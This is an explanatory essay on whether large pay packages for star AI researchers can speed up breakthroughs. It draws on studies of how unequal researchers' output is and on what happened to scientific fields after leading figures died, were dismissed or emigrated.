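# Star researchers, talent bidding wars and whether money can buy AI breakthroughs

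## The question and the background it needs

Frontier labs are the organisations that train AI models at or near the best current level. They compete for chips, data and people, and in 2025 the pay offered to some researchers exceeded the research spending of whole university departments. Meta recruited Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old AI researcher, on a deal that the New York Times put at $250 million over four years, according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). That comes to $62.5 million a year, though such packages include a lot of stock, which loses value if Meta's share price falls. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* gives $25.4 million as the median yearly research spending of the seven largest US computer science departments that responded. This figure counts only research money from outside sources, so a department's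 full cost is higher and the comparison is rough. USC's *By the Numbers* reports that a $260 million gift, nearly the same sum as Deitke's reported package, is helping the university's computing school add 60 faculty by 2030.

Does spending on this scale produce ideas that would otherwise have come much later or not at all? The answer matters to Meta's shareholders and to anyone trying to forecast AI. If the pace of AI progress depends on new ideas, and money cannot make them come sooner, then even a very rich industry may have to wait for them.

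### What goes into a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, names three inputs that drive progress in frontier AI. Compute is the computing power that labs use to train and run models and to carry out experiments. Data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. Algorithms are the methods, such as the model's structure and training procedure. People are a fourth input, and they contribute largely through the other three, by finding better algorithms, preparing data and keeping very large numbers of chips in use.

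These inputs have grown fast. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites growth in lab headcount of roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT appeared.

Training runs in stages. In pretraining, developers feed a model a huge and varied set of examples to give it broad knowledge. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Algorithmic efficiency describes how much compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If an old method needs compute C to reach that level and a new one needs only C/f, the efficiency gain is f, and adopting the new method is equivalent to having f times as many chips. *Effective compute* is the actual compute multiplied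 by this gain. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that better algorithms, cheaper hardware and larger investment together increase effective compute about tenfold a year.

Estimates of the algorithmic part of that growth vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report* puts it at two- to sixfold a year. An essay from the research group Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold, and argues that better training data may account for most of it. Filtering text and writing practice problems takes skill, but a company can order that work in bulk. If the essay is right, some of the measured "algorithmic" progress owes little to rare insight.

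In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the full development cost of four earlier models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. Research staff accounted for 29–49% of the total, computing hardware for 47–64% and energy for 2–6%. The estimates assumed median pay of $330,000 a year, so they reflect the market before the nine-figure packages. Compute budgets have also grown. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's account of who uses AI chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

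### What researchers do with it

The eight researchers interviewed for Owen (2024), *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, described their work as a loop of forming a hypothesis, running an experiment, reading the result and starting again. To test whether a different way of encoding word order would help a language model, for example, a researcher might change only that component in a small model, train the original and changed versions, and compare them. Researchers call this an ablation. The AI company Hugging Face writes in its guide to training language models, *The Smol Training Playbook*, "Every big model starts with a small ablation." Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said they remove most bugs at small scale before they attempt larger runs. The work is messier than published papers suggest, and Hugging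 Face mentions debugging at two in the morning.

This experimentation uses most of the compute that labs devote to research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and that only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

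Somebody then has to decide which small result deserves a large run. Small runs are cheap, but they are only a proxy for how a method will perform at scale. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, notes that a lab may have to spend millions of dollars on compute before it learns how a new pretraining method performs on a frontier model. Skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth the effort is called research taste. It is a large part of what bidders hope to get from a star researcher, someone whose past output or reputation puts them far above most of their field.

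In 2024, Owen's interviewees spent far more time coding and debugging than forming hypotheses, although six of the eight stressed how much the hypotheses mattered. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes how frontier labs now use AI agents to write code and run experiments, while people direct, test and review. Human researchers are increasingly left with choosing which ideas to pursue, and the supply of that skill is disputed.

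### Three things money might buy

A lab that spends heavily on researchers may be trying to catch up with rivals, speed up its steady improvement or make a breakthrough. Success at one of these goals is weak evidence that such spending can achieve the others.

Catch-up means reaching a level that other labs have already reached, largely with methods those labs already know. The Chinese lab DeepSeek is the usual example. Within months, and with less training compute, it seemed to match OpenAI's o1, a model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. Epoch AI adds, in a piece on labs with little compute, that this was true at least on some benchmarks. Denain and Wu give several reasons why following should be cheaper than leading. Ideas spread through publications and rumours, a follower can train on the outputs of a leader's model, and sometimes just knowing that something is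 possible helps. Training on a stronger model's outputs, called distillation, cannot by itself push the frontier forward because it needs a stronger model to copy.

Meta's hiring looks like an attempt to catch up with rivals. Lutz (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*, attributed it to the company's need to close the gap with OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek after a tepid reception for its Llama 4 model. Hiring of this kind can fully achieve its aim without adding to what the field knows.

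Steady improvement comes from many small gains. METR studied it in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Two prolific contributors told METR, in effect, that a further gain of one percentage point takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500 per 1%. The figure is very uncertain because it rests on two interviews and an AI model's rough estimates of the effort behind each contribution. Even so, it gives labs a rough idea of what more of this kind of progress would cost.

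A breakthrough, or conceptual advance, is a new idea that changes what AI systems can do or how people build them. The standard example is the Transformer, the model architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. LSTMs, an earlier type of language model, read text one word after another. A Transformer uses a mechanism called attention to weigh the relevant parts of a passage together. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced the efficiency gains of the past decade. They removed modern components from a small Transformer and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most single changes made less than a twofold difference. Moving from LSTMs to Transformers made a larger difference that grew with scale, from about eightfold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a more demanding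 one. Extrapolating to 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold, to which the Transformer contributes a factor of 352. The next item on their list, a better way to divide compute between model size and data, contributes a factor of 3.7.

The Epoch AI essay reasonably objects that this extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude of compute, so the exact factors deserve little trust. The pattern of one large change among many small ones seems more reliable, although the experiments leave out most of the effect of better data. The results also show why research taste is hard to replace with small tests, since a small trial of the Transformer would have revealed only a fraction of the idea's value.

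No comparable price exists for breakthroughs. METR chose the speedrun partly because progress there is regular, and it warns that the return on spending is much harder to estimate where advances come as occasional breakthroughs after months of effort. Paying for steady improvement may occasionally produce a larger idea too, but not reliably. Speedrun contestants invented Muon, a training method that has since spread widely, while pursuing small gains.

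### The argument from scarce insight

Transformative AI usually means AI that would change the economy and society about as deeply as the industrial revolution did. One argument for expecting it later rather than sooner is as follows.

1. Transformative AI needs further conceptual advances, beyond larger versions of present methods.
2. Those advances come from rare human insight.
3. Money cannot produce that insight on demand.
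4. So abundant funding shortens the wait for transformative AI less than the size of the funding suggests.

The conclusion is that money helps, but only up to a point. Suppose, for illustration, that ten years of work remain, with six spent waiting for the right ideas and four spent building and testing. If money speeds up the building and testing by a factor of k, the wait is 6 + 4/k years. Doubling the speed cuts the wait from ten years to eight, and no budget can cut it below six. If the proportions were reversed, the minimum would be four years, and if no new ideas were needed, there would be no minimum of this kind. Nobody knows the real split, and a good deal of the disagreement about timelines is about what it is.

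Premise 1 is open to question. The *International AI Safety Report* describes four OECD scenarios for 2030. In one, progress stalls, and possible causes include a lack of major algorithmic breakthroughs and shortages of compute or investment. In another, progress stays rapid, and extending existing approaches may be enough to overcome present weaknesses. The report treats both as plausible.

Premise 3 is easy to misread. Money can move an insightful person from one lab to another, and this may well be worth the price to the lab that wins the bidding. But the field as a whole gains only if the person thinks better there, with more compute or better colleagues, or if high pay attracts people who would otherwise have done something else. Otherwise, the move doesn't bring the next breakthrough any sooner.

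This argument has two main rivals. The first holds that money does buy progress, through compute and pay. More compute means more experiments, and a lab that can test a hundred ideas depends less on anyone's gift for picking the right one. Important ideas may also need a lot of compute before anyone can tell that they are important. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, found that the biggest algorithmic advances of the past took a lot of compute to develop and validate. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) goes further and attributes gains at the frontier mainly to growth in training compute. Pay works more slowly, by attracting able people into the field and keeping them there. People who hold this view reject premise 3, and some also reject premise 1.

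On the other rival view, ideas arrive when the groundwork is ready, regardless of who works where. Once the right hardware, data and earlier results exist, several groups are within reach of the next step, and if one misses it, another will soon find it, much as Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently. Insight is then common enough that premise 2 fails, and a record-breaking offer mainly determines who gets there first. The implications for timelines depend on the groundwork. Money can speed it up if it is mostly chips and data, but may do much less if it is a long chain of ideas that each depend on the last.

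Each premise needs different evidence. For premise 1, the relevant studies divide recent gains among compute, data and new methods. Premise 2 claims that the insight is both rare and human. Data on how unequal researchers' output is, and on what happened to scientific fields after a leading figure died, help to show whether it is rare. Whether it must be human depends on how well AI systems now propose and choose research ideas. The evidence on premise 3 is how much of a star's performance survived the move to a new employer, what Meta released after its hiring spree, and how labs that spent far less on famous names fared. This evidence is more direct for catching up than for breakthroughs, because a lab can show within a year or two that it has caught up, while a breakthrough may take longer to appear and even longer for others to recognise.

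## How unequal researchers' output is, and how much of it is the person

If good ideas come from a few unusual people, researchers' output should look very unequal. In most fields where anyone has counted, it does. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka published a count of papers by chemists and physicists. He found that the number of authors with n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n²:

authors with n papers ≈ (authors with one paper) / n²

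Under Lotka's law, for every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, this implies that about 6% of authors have ten or more, and that they wrote about 45% of all papers. A distribution like this, in which a few very large values make up much of the total, has a heavy tail.

Counts of researchers' output usually start from a list of papers, so they miss everyone who published nothing. *Which Scientific Elite?* (Larivière, Macaluso and colleagues, 2009) started instead from a list of all 13,479 university researchers in Quebec. Nearly a third published nothing in the main indexed journals over eight years. In the natural sciences, engineering and health, 15–20% of researchers received 80% of the citations. Output is similarly unequal in large laboratories. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) gives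 a typical example in which more than a third of the professional staff published nothing in four years and a very small fraction wrote a large part of the papers.

Who counts as a star depends on the measure. Larivière and colleagues ranked the Quebec researchers by papers, citations, number of funded projects and total funding. About 20% were in the top tenth on at least one of these measures, and only 3.2% on all four. If the same people had been in the top tenth on every measure, both figures would have been 10%.

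### How far ahead the very best are

Lotka's law is a power law, a formula in which the number of people falls as a fixed power of their output. It can't hold at the highest outputs because careers end. Taken literally, it also has no finite average, since counting ever more prolific authors keeps raising the average without limit. *Heavy-tailed distribution of the number of papers within scientific journals* models people as more likely to publish in a journal once they have published there, until they retire. The model produces a tail that is heavy but lighter than a power law's, and the real counts have the same shape.

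Other studies find a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the ordinary bell curve. Moreira, Zeng and Amaral (2015), in *The Distribution of the Asymptotic Number of Citations to Sets of Publications*, fitted one to the citation counts of each researcher's papers. Among 1,283 researchers with at least 50 papers each, their statistical test rejected the lognormal for only 2.88%. That test covers the spread among each researcher's own papers, and the lognormal may understate the spread between researchers. *The productivity of top researchers*, which uses data on 140,971 researchers, finds that the lognormal systematically underestimates those at the very top.

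The disagreement is about a small number of people, but they are the ones companies bid for. The table below compares the output of an unusually productive researcher with the median researcher's under three assumptions. If output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20% of the median, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.09 standard deviations above the median, produces 1 + 3.09 × 0.2 ≈ 1.6 times as much as the median researcher. If output is lognormally distributed and its logarithm has a standard deviation (σ) of 1, a researcher at the same percentile produces e^3.09 ≈ 22 times as much.

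| How rare the researcher is | Normal, 20% standard deviation | Lognormal, σ = 1 | Lotka's law with no upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.5 | 10 | about 60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6 | 22 | about 600 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 116 | about 600,000 |

The bottom right-hand figure is absurd, which also shows why the tail has to bend. The gap between the best person and the second-best also depends heavily on the distribution. In a field of 1,000 people, the best typically beats the second-best by about 3% under the normal distribution and 23% under the lognormal. Under Lotka's law, the best typically produces twice as much as the second-best. So two companies could agree that researchers are very unequal and still disagree about how much extra to pay for the top one.

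### Why small advantages might multiply

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, offered an explanation for the lognormal in 1957. An ecologist's essay, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, sets out his argument. To publish a paper, a researcher has to clear eight hurdles:

1. think of a good problem
2. work on it
3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write up
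5. write adequately
6. make use of criticism
7. submit the paper
8. persist with any changes the journal wants

If p₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, p₂ the second and so on, a researcher's rate of publishing is proportional to the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈. Someone whose chance of clearing each hurdle is 50% above average therefore publishes 1.5⁸ ≈ 26 times as much as someone with average chances.

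The lognormal follows because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. The differences at each step don't have to be large. If people typically vary by a factor of about 1.4 at each of eight independent steps, the result is close to the σ = 1 case in the table. Someone 50% better than typical at all eight steps would have a 26-fold lead, but hardly anyone would be. About one person in 1,700 would still reach that lead, for example by being far ahead at a few steps and ordinary at the rest.

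Multiplying the steps also means that a researcher with brilliant ideas who never finishes anything scores close to zero. Several readers of the essay replied that a collaborator can cover for a weak step, and big labs do this all the time. If AI agents brought everyone to the same level on six of the eight steps, the person who is 50% better at every step would produce only 1.5² ≈ 2.3 times as much. But agents could also widen the gap if a person with good ideas uses the time saved to test many more of them.

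Shockley's account fits the data, but so do others. For example, if early success brings money and attention, which bring more success, output becomes skewed even among people who start out equal. Researchers have to follow individuals over time to find out how much of the inequality comes from the person.

### Ability and luck

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) analyzed thousands of scientific careers in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. Their sample included 2,887 physicists, according to EASE's *Evolution of impact and productivity* (2017), a digest for science editors, and they repeated the analysis in other disciplines. They measured a paper's impact by its citations after ten years. Only 5% of the scientists ever wrote a paper that reached 200 citations in that time.

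The best-known finding, which Sinatra and colleagues call the random-impact rule, is that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn published his prize-winning work late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire. Most scientists do have their biggest hit within 20 years of their first paper, but the amount they publish at each stage explains this. When the team shuffled the order of each scientist's papers and changed nothing else, the shuffled careers were indistinguishable from the real ones.

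So perhaps a hit is a lottery win, and prolific people simply hold more tickets. The team simulated exactly that, with every scientist drawing papers from the same pool, and it didn't match the data. In reality, scientists whose other papers had done well also tended to have the biggest hits, and to a degree that the lottery could not reproduce. Something carries over from one paper to the next. The team then wrote the impact of a paper as

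impact = Q × p

where p is the potential of the project, drawn at random from a distribution that is the same for everyone, and Q is a multiplier that belongs to the scientist and stays constant. Fitting this to the data gave a variance of 0.93 for the logarithm of p and 0.21 for the logarithm of Q. For a single paper, then, Q accounts for 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93), or about 18% of the variation, and the luck of the project accounts for the rest.

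Differences between scientists matter more for extreme results, which are the most relevant here. A scientist at the 99.9th percentile of Q has a multiplier about 4.1 times the median. Under the fitted distributions, a paper by the median scientist has roughly a 1 in 5,700 chance of reaching 200 citations in ten years, compared with about 1 in 57 for a paper by the scientist at the 99.9th percentile. The fourfold multiplier therefore makes reaching 200 citations about a hundred times as likely, though 56 out of 57 of the top scientist's papers would still fall short. These odds are rough because they depend on the lognormal holding far out in the tail.

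Citations are similarly lopsided across the papers of actual stars. Petersen, Stanley and Succi (2011), in *Statistical regularities in the rank-citation profile of scientists*, ranked the papers of each of 100 very prominent physicists by citations. On average, citations fell with rank r roughly as 1/r^0.92, so a physicist's tenth most cited paper had about 12% as many citations as the most cited one.

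Total career output is more unequal than Q, because people also differ in how many papers they write, and those with a high Q write slightly more. Combining Q and the number of papers, using the fitted values, gives a σ of about 0.85, which puts the one-in-1,000 scientist at about 14 times the median. The lognormal column of the table is therefore somewhat too high for these scientists.

I think Q reflects more than talent. Sinatra and colleagues interpret it as the ability to take advantage of available knowledge, but the method picks up anything that stays with a scientist for a whole career, which could include a famous department, strong colleagues or a well-known name. Q also isn't constant for everyone. Moreira and colleagues split each researcher's papers into an early, a middle and a late third, and found that 25% of researchers had a significant trend in how well cited their papers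 were, more often upwards than downwards. Liu, Wang and colleagues found in *Hot streaks in artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2018) that a person's best works tend to cluster in time, although the cluster can come at any point in a career.

This suggests that employers should look at a researcher's whole record. A long run of good papers is much stronger evidence of a high Q than one celebrated paper, because the success of any single paper depends mostly on luck.

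### Ability and accumulated advantage

Productive scientists mostly stay productive. Kwiek and Szymula, in *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes*, traced about 325,000 late-career scientists in 38 OECD countries back to the start of their careers. At each career stage, they sorted the scientists into the top 20%, middle 60% and bottom 20% of their discipline by output. Of the early-career top group, 60.2% were still in the top group in mid-career, three times what chance would give. Only 1.6% of the early-career bottom group had reached the top group by mid-career. They weighted papers by journal prestige, but the results barely changed when they dropped the weighting or split credit among co-authors.

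Smaller studies that they review also find some persistence among top researchers. Turner and Mairesse found that 66% of the most productive quarter of 497 French physicists stayed in that quarter between 1986 and 1997. Abramo and colleagues found less persistence in Italy, where about a third of 2,883 top performers kept their rank through three successive four-year periods.

Even so, Kwiek and Szymula's counts imply that about 38% of the mid-career top group had come up from the middle, so an employer who hired only early stars would have missed many of the later ones. Their sample includes only people who were still publishing after at least 25 years, so it excludes early stars who left for industry and stopped publishing, as many AI researchers have.

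Sociologists have two explanations for why productive scientists tend to stay productive. The "sacred spark" hypothesis is that scientists differ from the outset in ability and motivation, and the most able and motivated keep producing. The cumulative advantage hypothesis is that each success makes the next one easier. Robert Merton (1968) called this the Matthew effect, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew that whoever has will receive more. Well-known scientists get more credit for similar work, and the credit brings grants, students and equipment.

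Allison and Stewart tested cumulative advantage in 1974. If it operates, output should become more unequal as a generation of scientists ages, and in their survey data it was more unequal among older scientists than younger ones. This is suggestive, but the sacred spark could produce a similar pattern if less able people gradually give up research. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) provide better evidence in *The Matthew effect in science funding*. They compared Dutch researchers who had narrowly won an early grant with others who had narrowly missed it and had almost identical scores. Over the next eight years, the winners collected more than twice as much funding. The two groups were about equally good to begin with, so the early win itself must have caused much of the gap. The funding gap does not show that the winners had better ideas.

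I think both explanations are partly right and that nobody has a good estimate of the split. The 60% persistence figure fits either. The split matters a great deal to a lab that wants to hire a star, because recruits bring their ability with them but may leave behind some of their accumulated advantage, such as a good team, familiar tools and first pick of the students. But a frontier lab can give a new recruit more compute than any university could, which is an advantage of the same kind.

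### Is job performance heavy-tailed at all?

Papers and citations are an unusual kind of output, and they don't capture most of a researcher's daily work. But O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, argued that heavy tails are general across occupations. In 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, they found that a power law generally fitted better than the bell curve personnel managers had long assumed. In a follow-up, *Star Performers in Twenty-First Century Organizations*, Aguinis and O'Boyle (2014) attributed the rise of stars to changes in the nature of work.

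Much depends on what they counted as performance. According to SHRM, a professional body for human resources managers, they measured professors by publications in the journals of their discipline, entertainers by awards and nominations, politicians by re-election, and athletes by scores and wins. Several of these measures record who won a contest, and contests exaggerate differences. If one runner is 1% faster than nine others, she may win most of their races, so the distribution of wins would have a heavy tail even though the distribution of speeds would not. mathbabe's *If you redefine “performance,” magical things happen* (2015) makes a similar criticism, and opens by imagining a contest among people who are all driven, talented and well prepared.

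Beck, Beatty and Sackett argued more systematically in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014) that heavy tails often come from how performance is measured. Counting rare events puts most people at zero or one, and selecting only people who have already succeeded cuts off the lower part of the distribution. They found that performance looks much closer to a bell curve when a measure adds up many different behaviours and covers everybody in the job.

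The objection is reasonable for the academic data. The 140,971 researchers in the sample mentioned earlier, from O'Boyle and Aguinis, produced 253,634 publications, an average of 1.8 each. With so few papers per person, most of the differences are between one paper and two, and the sample excludes researchers with none in the selected journals.

However, I don't think it settles the matter for AI, because whether a tail is heavy depends on what the employer values. If a lab needs someone to keep a training cluster running, review code and help colleagues, the sum of many behaviours is the right measure, and the best person may be 1.6 times as good as the median. A lab that wants the one idea that changes how everyone trains models is paying for rare events and should expect a heavy tail. But rare events are also the hardest to attribute to a person, because luck plays such a large part in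 them.

### What anyone has measured among AI researchers

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much researchers inside frontier labs differ in output. Claims that the best are worth ten or a hundred good colleagues rest on anecdote. High pay doesn't prove these claims, because a small edge can be worth a lot to a company with a huge compute budget.

Research taste has been studied less than engineering. *LLMs Don’t Have Superhuman Research Taste* explains that taste should matter a lot because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same compute.

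In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) come closest to measuring experimental taste directly. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and gave them eight AI research problems, including choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The experts designed the experiments and interpreted the results without AI, while the same AI coding agent did the implementation for everyone. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The score compares how much computing time researchers need to reach the same result, so someone who needs 20 hours is scored as having twice the experimental taste of someone who needs 40.

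This is a good design for the purpose because it removes coding skill and rewards results instead of reputation. But Jaffe and Sherburn built it to compare AI models with people, and we can't learn much from it about how people compare with each other. There were twenty-four experts for eight problems, or three per problem, and the human baseline is the best attempt on each. That is too few to distinguish a better researcher from a luckier run.

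The experiment does give some idea of what good taste looks like in practice. The people with the strongest runs began by measuring how much the score varied when nothing important had changed, and later rejected any single-run improvement smaller than that. The final submissions were not very original. Of the human ones, 72% combined published methods, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% structurally altered a component. None introduced a component that was new to the literature. So even a much larger version of this experiment would mostly measure skill at steady improvement. It also leaves out the choice of problem, which may be where stars differ most from everyone else.

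Judging proposals is closer to that choice. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers which of two research proposals was better. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark kept only comparisons in which they felt strongly confident. A human expert was still estimated to agree with the benchmark's answers just 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nobody ran the proposed projects to see which turned out better, so this figure measures agreement rather than accuracy. Still, if experts who have discussed the proposals disagree on about a quarter of the clearer cases, a hiring committee will find it hard to tell who has the best taste.

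That leaves papers and citations, which are poor proxies for this group. Frontier labs keep many of their methods secret, so a researcher who joined one several years ago may have done their best work there and published none of it. Deciding not to spend millions of dollars on a bad training run is valuable but doesn't produce a paper. When labs do publish, credit is hard to divide. The Transformer paper had eight authors, and a note on its first page describes them as equal contributors listed in random order. Even this paper, published in 2017, won't have a ten-year citation count, the kind Sinatra and colleagues used, until 2027.

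## What happens to a field when a star is lost

A star's value to a field depends on what would have happened without them, so a researcher can produce twenty times as much as a typical colleague and still be replaceable. Suppose a star publishes an important idea in March. If a rival would have published it in June, the star gets the credit but the field gains only three months. If nobody else would have found it for ten years, the field gains ten years. The publication record looks the same in both cases, so counting papers or citations can't distinguish them.

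To estimate how losing a scientist affects a field, economists have studied events that removed scientists for reasons unrelated to how their research was going, such as sudden deaths, a political purge and the fall of the Soviet Union.

### The collaborators left behind

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. They traced 5,267 medical school faculty members who had written at least one paper with one of these stars, and matched nearly all of them with similar scientists whose star coauthor was still alive. To adjust for quality, they gave more weight to papers in more heavily cited journals.

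After the death, the coauthors' output fell by about 8% compared with the matched group. Part of this fall was papers they would have written with the star. Excluding those papers, output fell by about 5%. The fall took three to four years to become statistically significant, and the coauthors' output did not recover later. Stars in the study had 47 such coauthors on average, so the combined loss equals the work of roughly two to four average coauthors, in addition to the star's own lost output.

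Interrupted projects can't explain much of this, because the typical pair had last published together about nine years before the death. Lost patronage doesn't seem to explain it either. Coauthors did no worse if the star had connections to the panels that award government grants, and former trainees did no worse than others. Overlap in research topics mattered more. The estimates imply a fall of about 17% for the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, and about 6% for the rest. Working at the same institution made no clear difference.

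Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas. They call the case circumstantial, since a star might also have helped people in ways the data don't record, such as by putting in a word with a journal editor. But if they are right, a star contributes more than their own papers show. However, the study covers only people who had worked with the star, and other researchers may have made up for the loss.

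### The outsiders who move in

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied whole subfields and found that other researchers did move in after a star died. It covered 452 stars who died between 1975 and 2003, some suddenly and some after an illness. For each paper from a star's laboratory in the last five years of the star's life, a text-matching algorithm collected the other papers on the same narrow topic. The study compared the resulting 3,076 small subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose star was still alive.

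Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% in the affected subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Since collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, the smaller percentage rise outweighs the larger percentage fall:

0.89 × 8.6% − 0.11 × 20.7% ≈ 5.4%

This is close to the team's direct estimate of a 5.2% overall increase, which is too imprecise to distinguish from no change. The counts leave out the star's own papers, and including them would make the total look worse, but there is no sign that these subfields collapsed.

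The additional papers were also unusually highly cited. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that ended up in the most cited 1% of their year, but no more in the least cited quarter. Their authors were mostly newcomers to the subfield rather than the star's old competitors. They worked on its central problems but drew on more recent research from elsewhere, and they were less likely to cite the star.

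Very few of the stars could have kept outsiders from entering the field earlier. Only three of the 452 had sat on a government grant panel in the five years before they died, and another three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure in the field. Consistent with this, the increase was larger where the star had been more eminent. It was smaller where the star's old collaborators still controlled much of the funding.

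The newcomers wrote more papers in the star's subfield and fewer in others, so their total output did not rise. The 8.6% is therefore mostly a shift of effort between subfields, not evidence that science does better when its leaders die. The study shows that other researchers will fill a gap if the problems are attractive enough, and that they will often take a different approach from the star's.

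A biologist can often change topic with an ordinary laboratory, but an AI researcher who wants to test a new pretraining method at full scale needs compute that only a few organisations have. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to have the advantage in fields that need expensive, specialised equipment, though they leave open whether their results apply to industrial research. If a frontier lab's leading researcher left the field, researchers at other frontier labs would be the most likely to fill the gap.

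### Dismissals, bombs and new hires

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically suspect scientists from German universities. A decade later, Allied bombs destroyed many buildings at the same universities. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used the two events to compare the loss of people with the loss of facilities. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the decline persisted in the long run. The same percentage loss of facilities caused a temporary drop of only 0.05 standard deviations.

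Departments that lost stars did much worse, which Waldinger attributes to stars attracting other successful scientists. This helps explain the results of two of his earlier studies, which Borjas and Doran summarise in *Which Peers Matter?* Doctoral students suffered when their eminent supervisors left Germany, but the professors who stayed in the affected departments published as much as before. A department can therefore decline for decades without its remaining professors getting any worse, because it no longer attracts people as good as those it lost.

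The pattern reverses when a department hires a star. *Why Stars Matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2014) followed departments of evolutionary biology before and after such a hire. Existing staff became more productive if they worked on related topics and less productive if they didn't, with no overall gain. Most of the benefit came from later recruits, who were better than those the department could attract before, and the effect was strongest at middle-ranking institutions. A lab that isn't yet among the leaders might reasonably pay a famous researcher partly for the people who will follow.

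None of this measures how much the field lost, because many of the dismissed scientists found posts in Britain or the United States and continued their research there. Their old departments suffered a permanent loss, but physics and chemistry as a whole lost much less. Similarly, when one AI lab hires a researcher from another, the researcher keeps working, and the field loses only the work that the move disrupts or the new employer keeps secret.

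The small effect of bombing may not carry over to modern research either. Lecture halls and general laboratories are fairly easy to replace. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes research on fires, floods and explosions at research institutions, which found that scientists who lost specialised equipment produced substantially less and that the reduction persisted. An AI researcher without a large cluster of chips is probably more like these scientists than like a professor whose building was damaged in 1944.

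### Mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

Mathematics needs little equipment, which makes it easier to see what people contribute. Of the 12,224 active Soviet mathematicians, 1,051 emigrated after 1992, and they were on average much more productive than the rest. Borjas and Doran measured what happened to those who stayed. A simple comparison could mislead, because mathematicians might have left fields that were already declining. Borjas and Doran therefore used the share of each person's peers who were Jewish to predict how many would leave, since Jewish mathematicians had stronger reasons to emigrate whatever the state of their field.

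On average, the researchers who stayed benefited from having fewer rivals. For each additional 10 percentage points of a field's researchers who emigrated, those who remained published about 7% more papers a year. Losing colleagues from the same department had no consistent effect. But for the 5% of authors with the best collaborators, output fell by about 8% for every 10% of those collaborators who left. This agrees well with the findings on sudden deaths, in which losing a star hurt close collaborators but gave others in the field more opportunity.

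The emigration also offers evidence on what happens when a country suddenly gains many stars. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran studied the 336 Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States. Between 1992 and 2008, the average emigrant published 20 more papers than the average American mathematician. But American mathematicians in the fields where the Soviets were strong published less than expected from their earlier records, wrote fewer highly cited papers and more often left research. The emigrants' papers roughly made up the difference, so total American output hardly grew.

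Part of the reason is that the number of jobs barely changed. Doctoral departments employed 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, so when an emigrant got a post, an American often missed out on it. AI labs have been expanding quickly, so a new star there need not displace anyone. Even so, adding talent to a field can produce surprisingly little when another input is fixed, as compute might be.

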